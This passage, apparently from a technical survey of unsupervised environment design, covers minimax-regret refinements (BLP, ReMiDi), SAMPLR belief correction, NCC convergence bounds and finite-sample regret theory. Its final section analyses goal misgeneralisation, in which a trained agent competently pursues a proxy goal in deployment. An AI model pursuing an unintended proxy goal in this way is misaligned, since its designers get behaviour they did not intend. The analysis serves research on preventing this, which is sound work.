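By Theorem 4.6, a BLP policy behaves like a perfect Bayesian policy after any history that can occur. It continues optimally under some belief about which level it is on and updates that belief by Bayes' rule. If the history first appeared in round i, the belief starts from Λᵢ, the generator's distribution in that round. Ordinary minimax regret has this property only on histories that the first round can produce, so a policy that stands still in ordinary mazes satisfies minimax regret but not its refinement. The beliefs still come from the generator's worst-case distributions, so they may be far from the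 frequencies the learner meets in deployment.

### How this differs from leximin

Leximin, an older tie-breaking rule from decision theory, compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst, and so on. Applied to regret, it would choose among minimax regret policies by their second-largest regret, wherever that occurs. The BLP refinement instead considers only the remaining levels and cannot change what the learner does on frozen histories.

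For example, suppose the robot at the junction can also stay where it is, and a third level that looks the same has a charger at the junction.

| Action | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Charger at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Turn right | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Guessing between left and right has regrets of 1, 1 and 0.9 on the three levels, while staying has regrets of 1, 1 and 0. Both are minimax regret policies, but leximin picks staying. The refinement's outcome depends on which policy the first round happens to reach. If it reaches guessing, that behaviour is frozen at the junction, and the regret of 0.9 on the third level remains in every later round. Beukman and colleagues describe true leximin regret as a goal for future work.

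### Why earlier behaviour has to stay frozen

Beukman and colleagues show with an example that applying minimax regret afresh after each history can destroy the original guarantee. The learner must bet $100 on which of two levels it is on, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Following the signal wins $98 on average, while always betting correctly would win $100, so the regret is $2 on both levels.

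Now suppose the learner works out its minimax regret choice only after seeing the signal. Both levels are still possible, and the rule does not account for how likely each one is. The problem is then the same as in the T-maze, and the solution is to bet at random. That policy has a regret of 100 for the game as a whole. When the learner applies the rule to each history separately, it does not use the information in the signal.

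Using the regret of the whole episode instead also fails. Suppose two levels look the same at first but require different first moves, and the learner can tell them apart only afterwards. Once the learner knows the level, a policy has no regret only if it made the right first move for that level. No policy can do this for both levels, so no policy satisfies the requirement at every history. The refinement avoids both difficulties because it changes behaviour only on histories that cannot occur on the levels already dealt with.

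### The ReMiDi experiments

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is a practical version of the refinement, built on robust PLR. In the maze experiments, it fills a buffer with high-regret levels for 1,000 iterations and then starts a new one, up to four in total. Before adding a level to a later buffer, it replays the learner's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects the level if the whole episode matches. If only the beginning matches, the level can enter the buffer, but the learner trains only on what happens after the episodes diverge.

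The same network plays all the levels, so an update for a new history can change what the network does on an old one. Its earlier behaviour is therefore only approximately frozen. ReMiDi also runs for a fixed number of iterations in each round, without checking whether the game has reached equilibrium.

Beukman and colleagues gave ReMiDi and robust PLR the true regret, to test the objective without estimation errors. They computed it from the shortest route in mazes, and for the robots they used the score of a fully trained policy as the best achievable return. In the six-level game, ordinary regret training soon chose only the third pair of levels and left avoidable regret on the other two pairs, while ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on all three. When each level had its own observation, ordinary training was enough to bring regret to zero on every level.

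In the maze experiment, each new random level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze. Robust PLR replayed almost only T-mazes and did poorly on the standard test mazes, while ReMiDi did better. Filtering out exact duplicates would not have helped robust PLR, because the T-mazes had random borders and no two were the same.

Another experiment used levels that replaced all the learner's observations with zeros. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these levels. ReMiDi again did better on ordinary test mazes, but the learners trained with robust PLR still solved many of them. Training on levels with high irreducible regret can therefore teach skills that partly carry over to ordinary levels.

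The lever game has 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the learner can see which one, the correct lever scores 1 and a wrong one −1. When the answer is hidden, the scores are 10 and −10. With the answer hidden, ReMiDi and robust PLR both chose correctly about one time in 64, the best possible by guessing. With the answer visible, ReMiDi always succeeded, but robust PLR failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

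The problem would remain even if hidden answers did not have larger scores. Guessing among hidden levers would then have a regret of 2 × 63/64, or about 1.97. A policy that always chose wrongly when the answer was visible would have a regret of 2, so the generator would show those levels. But the learner could bring its regret on them down to 1.97 by choosing correctly one time in 64, the same rate as guessing, and minimax regret would not require it to do better.

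In the last experiment, simulated robots had to walk forward on some levels, which altered the strength of their movements. On the other levels, the robot had to guess whether one number in its action should be positive or negative, for a reward of 10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. Guessing each sign half the time has an irreducible regret of 10,000, far more than a robot can lose by walking badly. The table shows the average return for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs.

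| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that lowers return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these settings to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where a single policy can often do well on every level. Inaccurate estimates can also hide irreducible regret. If the antagonist in a T-maze also has to guess, comparing the two learners' average returns gives an estimate of 0, while PAIRED's estimate would be close to the true value of 1. Stagnation may therefore become more common as regret estimates improve.

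The main practical obstacle to using ReMiDi is determining which histories the levels share. Replaying actions is enough in a deterministic simulator. For simulators with randomness, Beukman and colleagues suggest either adding the random seed to the level or training a model to predict how likely a history is on earlier levels. Adding the seed can create new irreducible regret, as in the coin bet. The full procedure may also need as many rounds as there are levels, although the experiments used at most four.

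### When a curriculum distorts beliefs

Hidden information causes a separate problem when the designer knows how common a hidden condition will be. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that cannot see black ice. Ice is rare, but a curriculum may show it often so that the car learns to handle it. The car then learns to expect ice and drives slowly in good weather.

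Suppose driving fast scores 10 on a dry road and −20 on ice, while driving slowly scores 6 on both.

| Speed | Dry road | Ice | Average with 5% ice | Average with 50% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | −5 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If 5% of roads are icy, driving fast is better on average, but a learner trained on a curriculum with 50% ice will drive slowly. The minimax regret policy drives fast with probability 2/15 and earns an average reward of about 6.3 on these roads. That is reasonable if the designer has no idea how common ice is, but a designer who knows could get a higher average reward from a policy that always drives fast.

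Jiang and colleagues show that changing how often levels appear doesn't change the best policy if the learner's observations reveal the relevant parameters and training covers every setting that can occur in deployment. For example, when a car's sensors show a bend in the road, the best way to steer doesn't depend on how common bends are. The distortion matters only for parameters that remain uncertain given the history, which they call aleatoric.

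The simplest correction, naive grounding, always draws the hidden parameters from their true distribution and lets the curriculum set everything else. This removes the bias, but in the example only one road in 20 would have ice, so the car would get little practice driving on ice.

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose the ice as well and corrects what the learner is trained on. At each step of a replayed level:

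1. The learner observes the road and chooses an action.
2. A belief model works out which hidden states are consistent with the history, and how likely each one is under the true distribution. The program draws one of them.
3. The simulator applies the learner's action in that state, which produces a fictitious reward and next state.
4. The learner trains on the fictitious result.

The learner encounters situations selected by the curriculum, but it learns what to expect in them from the true distribution. For example, a car may spend much of its training on icy roads, but until it has evidence of ice, its updates are calculated as if ice were rare.

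Jiang and colleagues proved that a policy optimal under this training is also optimal under the true distribution after every history that occurs in training. Their main theorem is about approximately optimal policies, whose shortfall after each history is calculated using beliefs based on the true distribution. If the expected shortfall is at most ε on the levels where it is largest, it is at most ε on every level. Training directly on the true distribution limits only the average shortfall, so a level with probability 1 in 1,000 could have a shortfall of 1,000ε. Like the guarantee for robust PLR, the theorem assumes that the curriculum finds the worst levels.

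SAMPLR also requires the true distribution of the hidden parameters and a simulator that can be set to a chosen state. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that all UED methods need the related ability to reset an environment to chosen parameters. The analysis assumes that the curriculum gives some probability to every setting that occurs in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails under regret stagnation, when the generator may show only T-mazes. SAMPLR therefore corrects beliefs about the levels the learner sees but does not bring back levels that the generator has stopped showing.

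### Testing SAMPLR on fruit and ice

In the first test, a learner had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The learner did not know which fruit was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3; otherwise the banana was correct and gave a reward of 10. Always eating the banana therefore earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

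Because the fruit affects only the final reward, SAMPLR and naive grounding are equivalent in this task. Domain randomisation had trouble learning to get through the rooms, so its mean return levelled off at about 1.0. Robust PLR did worst, while robust PLR with naive grounding learned to solve more complex layouts.

Robust PLR failed mainly because the curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct to exploit the learner's latest behaviour, and the learner kept adapting in response, as the robot did at the two doors. The minimax regret rule explains little of the failure. A policy that minimised the largest regret would eat the banana with probability 10/13 and earn about 2.8 on average, close to the best possible 3.0.

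The other test added invisible black ice to the car-racing simulator. On average, about 6% of track tiles were icy under the true distribution, and cars could not brake or accelerate on them. Jiang and colleagues trained ten cars per method on generated tracks and tested them on copies of Formula One circuits. The table shows average returns.

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
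|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did better on icier tracks, with statistically significant improvements at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. No method performed well once most of the track was icy.

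Robust PLR showed the learner less ice than domain randomisation did, which is the opposite of the bias in the introductory example of the cautious car. This is probably because dry tracks allow much higher returns and therefore higher regret. A designer cannot assume that a regret-based curriculum will overrepresent dangerous conditions.

These results also used an ideal belief model. A second simulator copied the exact state of the first at every step and drew new ice from the exact probabilities given the history. With a learned belief model, prediction errors could introduce a new bias into training.

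## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL assume that the learner and the generator are at an equilibrium, and none of the proofs shows that training reaches one.

Monette and colleagues point out that the proofs do not match how policies are trained. In the proof for PAIRED, the learner can mix finitely many deterministic policies, and expected regret is linear in the mixture's probabilities. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and regret is not convex in those weights. Suppose a single weight x sets a robot's steering, and a pillar stands straight ahead. The robot passes the pillar on the left at x = −1 and on the right at x = 1, with no regret either way, but hits it at x = 0, with a regret of 1. Regret is therefore not convex in x, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

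If the generator is also a network, its payoff is generally not concave in its weights. The minimax theorem needs convexity for one player and concavity for the other, so it does not apply to the weights.

### Gradient training without convexity

Without these properties, there may be no equilibrium to find. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to lower the value and the other chooses y to raise it. Whatever y is, the first player can reach −1, and whatever x is, the second can reach 1. The value can't be both, so at every point at least one player gains from a small change. The game does have an equilibrium if both players can choose their numbers at random, but a network has only one set of weights at a time, even if its policy randomises over actions.

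The minimax regret policy still exists if regret is continuous in the weights and the weights stay within fixed limits, because the learner can choose its policy first and the generator can respond. But training the two against each other is no longer guaranteed to find it. Jin and colleagues note that finding such a solution is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

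Gradient training can fail even in a game that does have an equilibrium. In the two-door game, let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door and q the probability that the generator chooses θ₁. The expected regret is

$$G=\tfrac13-\tfrac32\big(p-\tfrac23\big)\big(q-\tfrac13\big)$$

If both players repeatedly take a gradient step of size η, they spiral away from the equilibrium. Each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 9η²/4), so with η = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 62 steps until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Averaging p and q over time would help here, but averaging a network's weights generally would not.

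Better step rules cannot solve the problem in general. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-hard when each player chooses many numbers between 0 and 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast algorithm, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games. In ordinary gradient descent, the value of the function being minimised keeps falling, so it measures progress. The paper shows that no such measure exists when one player descends and the other ascends, which fits the cycling that practitioners observe.

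Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found a weaker form of hardness when each player controls a single number. A deterministic algorithm that can only look up values of the function and its gradient needs on the order of 1/√ε lookups for accuracy ε, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy requires at least about ten times as many.

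Both results concern worst-case smooth functions, and a particular simulator may be much easier. But *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the largest regret over a finite list of fully known tasks is itself NP-hard when the learner is restricted to one deterministic policy without memory. The problem is hard even though there is no generator to train and nothing to estimate. The proof turns a logical formula into a list of tasks for which a policy with zero regret exists exactly when the formula can be true.

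Lutz and colleagues also wrote an exact search program for small problems. They used it for cases where the operator learns the true task shortly before deployment and can choose among a few prepared policies. In all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced the largest regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero.

### A generator made of probabilities

Monette and colleagues avoid the generator's half of the problem by not using a network for it. Their method, NCC (short for "nonconvex-concave"), starts from a fixed buffer of N levels. The generator is just a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N, one for each level. If x stands for the weights of the policy network, the two players solve

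$$\min_x\,\max_y\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i)+\alpha H(y),\qquad H(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\log y_i$$

The first term is the expected regret, which is linear in y. The second is an entropy bonus with weight α, which rewards the generator for spreading its choices. The bonus makes the generator's objective strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so the generator has exactly one best reply to each policy.

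The bonus also makes the generator's best reply change gradually. Without it, the generator would put all its probability on the level with the highest regret and switch abruptly when another level's regret became higher. With it, each level's probability is proportional to exp(Regret/α). Suppose the robot at the two doors raises p from 0.66 to 0.67. Without the bonus, the generator switches from always choosing θ₁ to always choosing θ₂. With the bonus and α = 0.05, the probability of θ₁ falls only from 55% to about 48%.

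Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws levels according to y, and the learner plays them.
2. The learner takes a small gradient step to raise its return.
3. The program estimates the learner's regret on every level in the buffer.
4. The generator takes a much larger gradient step, and the program adjusts the result so that it is again a valid list of probabilities.

The generator takes larger steps than the policy so that it can keep up with the policy's changes. If the policy changes slowly, so does the best reply to it, and the generator can stay close to that reply. The learner then in effect minimises a single function, the highest value that the generator can reach against its policy. This function provides a measure of progress, which is missing when both players learn equally fast. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave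 Minimax Problems*, proved that this works for any smooth problem that is strongly concave for the faster player. Monette and colleagues showed that environment design meets these conditions under suitable assumptions.

### The convergence theorem

Write F(x) for the highest value that the generator can reach against the policy with weights x. The theorem guarantees that training finds weights where the gradient of F is shorter than a chosen tolerance ε. It depends on these assumptions:

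| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The buffer and the episodes are finite, and states and rewards are bounded | Returns cannot grow without limit |
| The policy's action probabilities change smoothly with its weights | The gradient cannot jump |
| The policy takes every action with probability at least ζ | Rare actions cannot produce enormous gradients |
| The generator gives every level probability at least ξ | The slope of the entropy bonus stays finite |
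| Gradient estimates are correct on average and come from large enough batches | Noise averages out |
| The generator's score is regret or negative return | One player's gain is the other's loss |

A network can meet the smoothness condition if it has bounded weights and smooth activation functions. Forced exploration can be a bigger problem. If a robot has to walk 60 steps beside a lava pit and enters the lava with probability 0.01 at each step, it falls in on 45% of its attempts. Training cannot remove this risk while exploration is forced.

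The regret estimate in the proof is the highest return that any single episode on the level could produce, minus the learner's average return. That highest return is the best achievable return if the level is deterministic, but luck can inflate it if the level itself is random, as with PAIRED's estimate.

Let D be the amount by which F has to fall from the initial policy to the best one. The number of training steps is then at most of the order of

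$$\frac{D\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ℓ limits how fast the gradients can change. Monette and colleagues print ε⁴ in the second denominator, but substituting their constants into the theorem by Lin and colleagues gives ε². The batch size must also grow like 1/ε², so the total number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁴. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the steps by 100 and the episodes by 10,000.

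The constant ℓ can be enormous. Monette and colleagues bound it by

$$\ell=\frac{T R_*}{\zeta}\Big(TL^2+K+\frac{L^2}{\zeta}+2TL\Big)+\frac{\alpha}{\xi}$$

where T is the episode length, R\* is the largest possible return in absolute value, and L and K measure how sharply the policy responds to its weights. With T = 250, R\* = L = K = 1, ζ = 0.01 and ξ = 10⁻⁵, ℓ is about 2 × 10⁷. For α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and D = 1, the bound is then of the order of 10²⁶ steps. Real training may be far quicker, since this is only an upper limit, but the theorem gives no practical indication of when to stop.

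The guarantee also doesn't establish that the final network is the good one. Lin and colleagues stress that their algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a suitable point at some iteration, and they return a randomly chosen iterate. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last iterate to future work.

### What a first-order equilibrium leaves open

Once training has found such a policy, gradient ascent can quickly find the generator's best reply. The resulting pair is an approximate first-order equilibrium, meaning neither player's gradient points to an improvement larger than the tolerance. Such an equilibrium differs from a minimax regret solution in two ways.

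The condition is local. Suppose every level in the buffer requires a robot to make 20 correct moves in a row, and a single wrong move ends the episode with no reward. If the current policy makes each correct move with probability 0.01, it succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and with L = 1 its gradient is at most 2 × 10⁻³⁷, far below any practical tolerance. All the levels have the same regret, so the generator cannot raise the regret by changing how often it picks each one. The pair therefore counts as a first-order equilibrium, although the regret is almost 1 on every level and another policy might solve them all. The theorem cannot rule out this failure because the gradient can be tiny either when the policy is good or when it succeeds too rarely to get a useful learning signal.

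The condition also covers only the buffer. As with replay, it guarantees nothing about a level that random sampling has missed.

A fixed buffer makes the δ in the earlier bound, V + ε + δ, easier to check. This term is how much the generator could gain by switching to the worst level. If the program can compute regret on all N levels, it can calculate δ as the largest regret minus the expected regret under y. But ε, how much the learner could gain by switching to any other policy, stays unknown because a small gradient does not limit it.

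### The cost of the entropy bonus

Even a perfect solution of the NCC objective is not quite a minimax regret policy, because the bonus changes what the learner minimises. Entropy lies between 0 and log N. If the generator can choose any probabilities, including zero, then

$$\max_i \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i)\;\le\;F(x)\;\le\;\max_i \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i)+\alpha\log N$$

The left side holds because the generator can put all its probability on the worst level. The right side holds because expected regret cannot exceed the largest regret, and the bonus cannot exceed α log N. Now let x̂ be the weights that minimise F over all possible weights, x_MMR the weights of a policy with the smallest worst-case regret on the buffer, and V_N that regret. Then

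$$\max_i \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_{\hat x},\theta_i)\;\le\;F(\hat x)\;\le\;F(x_{\mathrm{MMR}})\;\le\;V_N+\alpha\log N$$

The bonus therefore raises worst-case regret by at most α log N.

In the two-door game, the robot opens the left door slightly more than two-thirds of the time, and its worst-case regret rises above 1/3 by (α log 2)/3, a third of the increase the bound allows. With α = 0.05, the increase is small, about 0.012.

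With many levels, the cost can be large. Monette and colleagues used a buffer of 4,000 levels in their maze experiments and list two values of α, 0.05 and 0.032, of which the second appears to belong to the version that uses regret. The bound is 0.41 for the first and 0.27 for the second, on mazes where returns lie between 0 and 1. An actual policy can come close to it. Suppose α is 0.05 and the learner has only two options:

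| Policy | Regret on one level | Regret on the other 3,999 | Largest regret | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.915 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

Policy B has the lower value of F, so minimizing F exactly would give B, even though its largest regret is 0.4 higher. Many designers would also choose B, since it is perfect on nearly every level. The bonus moves the objective part of the way from the largest regret towards the average.

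Keeping α log N below 0.05 with N = 4,000 levels requires an α of about 0.006, which makes the first term in the convergence rate about 69 times as large as it is with α = 0.05. The minimum probability ξ raises the bound further, because the generator can no longer put all its probability on the worst level. The bound becomes (V_N + α log N)/(1 − (N − 1)ξ), which is about 4% higher when ξ = 10⁻⁵.

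### Experiments with NCC

Monette and colleagues tested NCC on mazes with 60 walls, on XLand-Minigrid and on Craftax, with ten training runs for each method. They report that it outperformed earlier methods in two of the three environments. In mazes, where the program could compute true regret, NCC had a higher average solve rate than PLR, SFL and domain randomisation. The difference was larger on the mazes where each policy did worst. On those mazes, NCC with true regret clearly outperformed every other method, including NCC with learnability. This is the most direct evidence that the objective works as intended when the program can measure regret.

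The biggest gain in average success came in XLand-Minigrid, but only when the generator used learnability instead of regret. In Craftax, NCC beat PLR but did about as well as SFL when both used the same new score. An NCC run in XLand-Minigrid took about 3.5 hours, compared with 9.3 for SFL and 2.8 for PLR.

The version in these experiments departs from the theorem in several ways, because following the theory exactly made performance worse:

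| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | One plain gradient step | Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm |
| Step sizes | Fixed | Adaptive |
| Buffer | Fixed | Fixed in Craftax; elsewhere, new levels replaced low-scoring ones |
| Entropy weight α | Positive and constant | 0 in XLand-Minigrid; declining in Craftax |
| Generator's score | Regret or negative return | Also learnability and PVL |

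With α = 0, the generator's problem is no longer strongly concave, so the proof does not cover the XLand-Minigrid runs. The largest improvement therefore came from a version without the entropy bonus, the fixed buffer or the regret score. The experiments are evidence that learning the level probabilities by gradient steps works in practice, but they do not test whether the theorem explains why.

The new score extends learnability to tasks that are not pass-or-fail. It multiplies the standard deviation of the learner's returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average return across the buffer. Monette and colleagues added the bell curve because returns also varied a lot on some levels where the learner did very badly. A level whose mean return is two standard deviations from the buffer's average gets about 14% of the score of an equally variable level at the average.

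The convergence proof does not cover learnability, because the players' goals are then not always opposed. If a learner raises its success rate on a level from 0.2 to 0.5, the level's learnability rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so both players gain. No single function is lowered by one player and raised by the other, so the argument with two step sizes no longer applies.

### Finite-sample bounds in supervised learning

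Supervised learning allows stronger results, because every predictor can be scored on the same fixed set of labelled examples. Agarwal and Zhang assumed a finite set of possible test distributions and n independent examples from a training distribution. For each test distribution w, their method weights each training example by how common it is in w relative to the training distribution. A predictor's estimated regret on w is its weighted loss minus the lowest weighted loss of any predictor. The method selects the predictor f̂ whose largest estimated regret across the test distributions is smallest.

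Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and do not jump when a prediction changes slightly. With high probability, the selected predictor satisfies, for every test distribution w,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_w(\hat f)\;\le\;V+O\!\left(\max_{w'}\Big[\sigma_{w'}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}}+B_{w'}\,\tfrac{d}{n}\Big]\right)$$

In this bound, B_w′ is the largest weight on any example, σ_w′ is the root mean square of the weights, and d grows with the logarithms of the number of test distributions and the variety of predictors. The bound does not assume an equilibrium, and a designer can estimate in advance how many examples are enough.

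For squared loss and a convex set of predictors, the error beyond V shrinks faster, like √(V·B·d/n) + B·d/n. Here B is the largest weight under any test distribution. If V is zero, B is 10, d is 20 and n is 100,000, this rate gives 0.002 before constant factors, while the general bound can be as high as about 0.047.

Regret makes the faster rate possible because it removes noise that no predictor can avoid. Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and μ may be anything from 1/2 to 1. The squared loss of a constant prediction f is

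$$(f-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

The second term is noise, which is largest at μ = 1/2. Minimising the worst-case loss selects f = 1/2, the best prediction for the noisiest distribution, but its regret is 1/4 when the outcome is always 1. Regret contains only the first term, so minimising the maximum regret selects f = 3/4, for which regret is at most 1/16.

Comparing two predictors on the same data also cancels noise, which makes regret easier to estimate than loss. Agarwal and Zhang proved that minimising worst-case loss can leave an error of order 1/√n in that loss, even under the assumptions that give regret the faster rate.

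The paper also gives an algorithm that plays the game in rounds. One player raises the probability of test distributions with high regret, and the other replies with the best predictor for the current mixture. After T rounds, a predictor drawn at random from those played has an expected regret on each test distribution that exceeds the minimax regret on the sample by at most 2B√(log|W|/T), where |W| is the number of test distributions. The paper makes the stronger claim that one of the individual predictors is this good, but this can fail without convexity. Suppose three predictors have regrets of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two distributions. The third has the lowest worst-case regret, but the algorithm never plays it, because for any mixture of the two distributions, one of the other predictors has an average regret of at most 0.5.

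The algorithm assumes a procedure that finds the best predictor for any weighting of the data. For a neural network, finding that predictor means solving the same nonconvex problem that Monette and colleagues solve only locally.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) extends the comparison with worst-case loss to linear predictors with several outputs. The test data may differ from the training data by any shift that moves the data points a root mean square distance of ε. Minimax regret achieves a worst-case regret of order κε², where κ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When there are at least as many inputs as outputs and κ is at least 2, minimising worst-case loss can give a worst-case regret about √m times as large, where m is the number of outputs. The difference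 disappears if the shift is small enough or there are only a few outputs.

They also proved finite-sample versions. For data without heavy tails, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and the size of the shift. Penalising the predictor for amplifying its inputs too strongly has the same rate as minimax regret and is easier to compute.

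Computing minimax regret is often harder than computing the best worst-case loss. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) notes that regret problems are intractable outside a few simple cases, even when the ordinary version is a linear optimisation problem. Linear regression is one of the exceptions, since Nietert and Kuhn found an exact convex form for it.

### Why these bounds do not carry over to policies

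A learner cannot score every policy on a fixed set of episodes, as it can score every predictor on a fixed set of labelled examples, because a policy's actions determine what it sees next. In principle, the learner can reweight old episodes, as Agarwal and Zhang do for single decisions. The weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Over a longer episode, these ratios multiply. If the old policy chose at random between two actions for 20 steps and the new one is deterministic, the largest weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound then requires far more than a million episodes, so in practice the learner must collect new ones whenever its policy changes substantially.

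Sample bounds exist for policies trained to maximise worst-case return. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, give a method that comes within ε of the best worst-case return using on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis assumes that the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately in each state, so the method can compute the worst case one state at a time. But in environment design, a single parameter such as friction often affects every state. Regret also links the states, because the best achievable return depends on the whole level.

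## Guarantees for deployment and the pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can come very close to the best average return in training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in simulated mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner and later faces mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it will still navigate efficiently to the corner, where there is no cheese.

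Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, a term from two 2022 studies led respectively by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah. It describes policies that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal the designer did not intend. Making a policy more capable can worsen the problem, because it then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues determined which training objectives rule it out.

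### Levels that separate two goals

Their model has two reward functions on the same levels, one for the true goal and one for a proxy goal. A level does not separate the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, since the shortest route to one is the shortest route to the other. A level is C-separating if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of more than C under the true goal. (The paper's own word is "distinguishing".)

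The word "some" matters because a single policy that is optimal for the proxy but ignores the cheese is enough to make a maze separating. If walls seal off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that ignores the cheese. The maze therefore counts as separating, even though a mouse looking for the corner might find the cheese by chance.

A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-separating. The remaining levels do not separate the goals. The dangerous case is α near 0 and β near 1. In the example below, α = 0.001, β = 1, C = 0.8, and training comes within ε = 0.01 of the best value of its objective. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the policy can see the whole level.

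### Why a good average allows the wrong goal

By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy within ε of the best average return in training that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

The proof constructs this policy one level at a time. On each separating level, the policy follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy and has a true regret above C, which exists by definition. On every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. Its regret on non-separating levels is zero, and its regret on any level is at most 1, so

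$$\text{shortfall in training}\;\le\;\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0\;=\;\alpha\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

$$\text{shortfall in deployment}\;>\;\beta\cdot C+(1-\beta)\cdot 0\;=\;\beta C$$

In the example, the mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in training, a tenth of the tolerance, but more than 0.8 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Policies that go to the cheese also meet the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't predict which kind training will produce.

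### Why low regret on every level rules it out

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. A policy that sees the level can use the best behaviour for each one, so the minimax value V is zero. If the largest regret of a policy π is within ε of V, its regret is at most ε on every level. For any deployment distribution over Θ,

$$\max_{\pi'}U_{\Lambda}(\pi')-U_{\Lambda}(\pi)\;=\;G(\pi,\Lambda)\;\le\;\max_{\theta}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

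In the example, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in deployment. The proof doesn't involve α, β, C or the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess which proxy the learner might pick up. If the mouse ignores the cheese, a regret-maximising generator can increase regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse has to learn to follow it. At an approximate equilibrium, the bound grows to ε + δ, where δ is the most the generator could still increase regret by switching levels.

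The converse also holds. If a policy is within ε of the best return under every level distribution, its regret is at most ε on every level, because these distributions include those that put all their probability on one level. Any policy that is robust to every shift within Θ is therefore an approximate minimax regret policy, however the designer trained it. A policy that only needs to handle some shifts may have high regret on levels that remain rare under those shifts.

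### Whether the comparison is fair

Both theorems use the same ε, but it is a much stricter demand in the second. A level with probability p contributes p times its regret to the average shortfall, so an average shortfall of at most ε implies only that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

The same reasoning applies to groups of levels. The separating levels in the example have a total probability of 0.001, so their average regret is at most 0.01/0.001 = 10. This bound is no restriction when returns lie between 0 and 1. Keeping their average regret below 0.01 would require a tolerance of 0.00001. If the group consists of a million equally likely mazes, keeping regret below 0.01 on each maze would require a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹.

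This is the factor B in Agarwal and Zhang's bounds, the largest multiple by which deployment can raise the frequency of any training example. In the mouse's case, B is at least β/α = 1,000.

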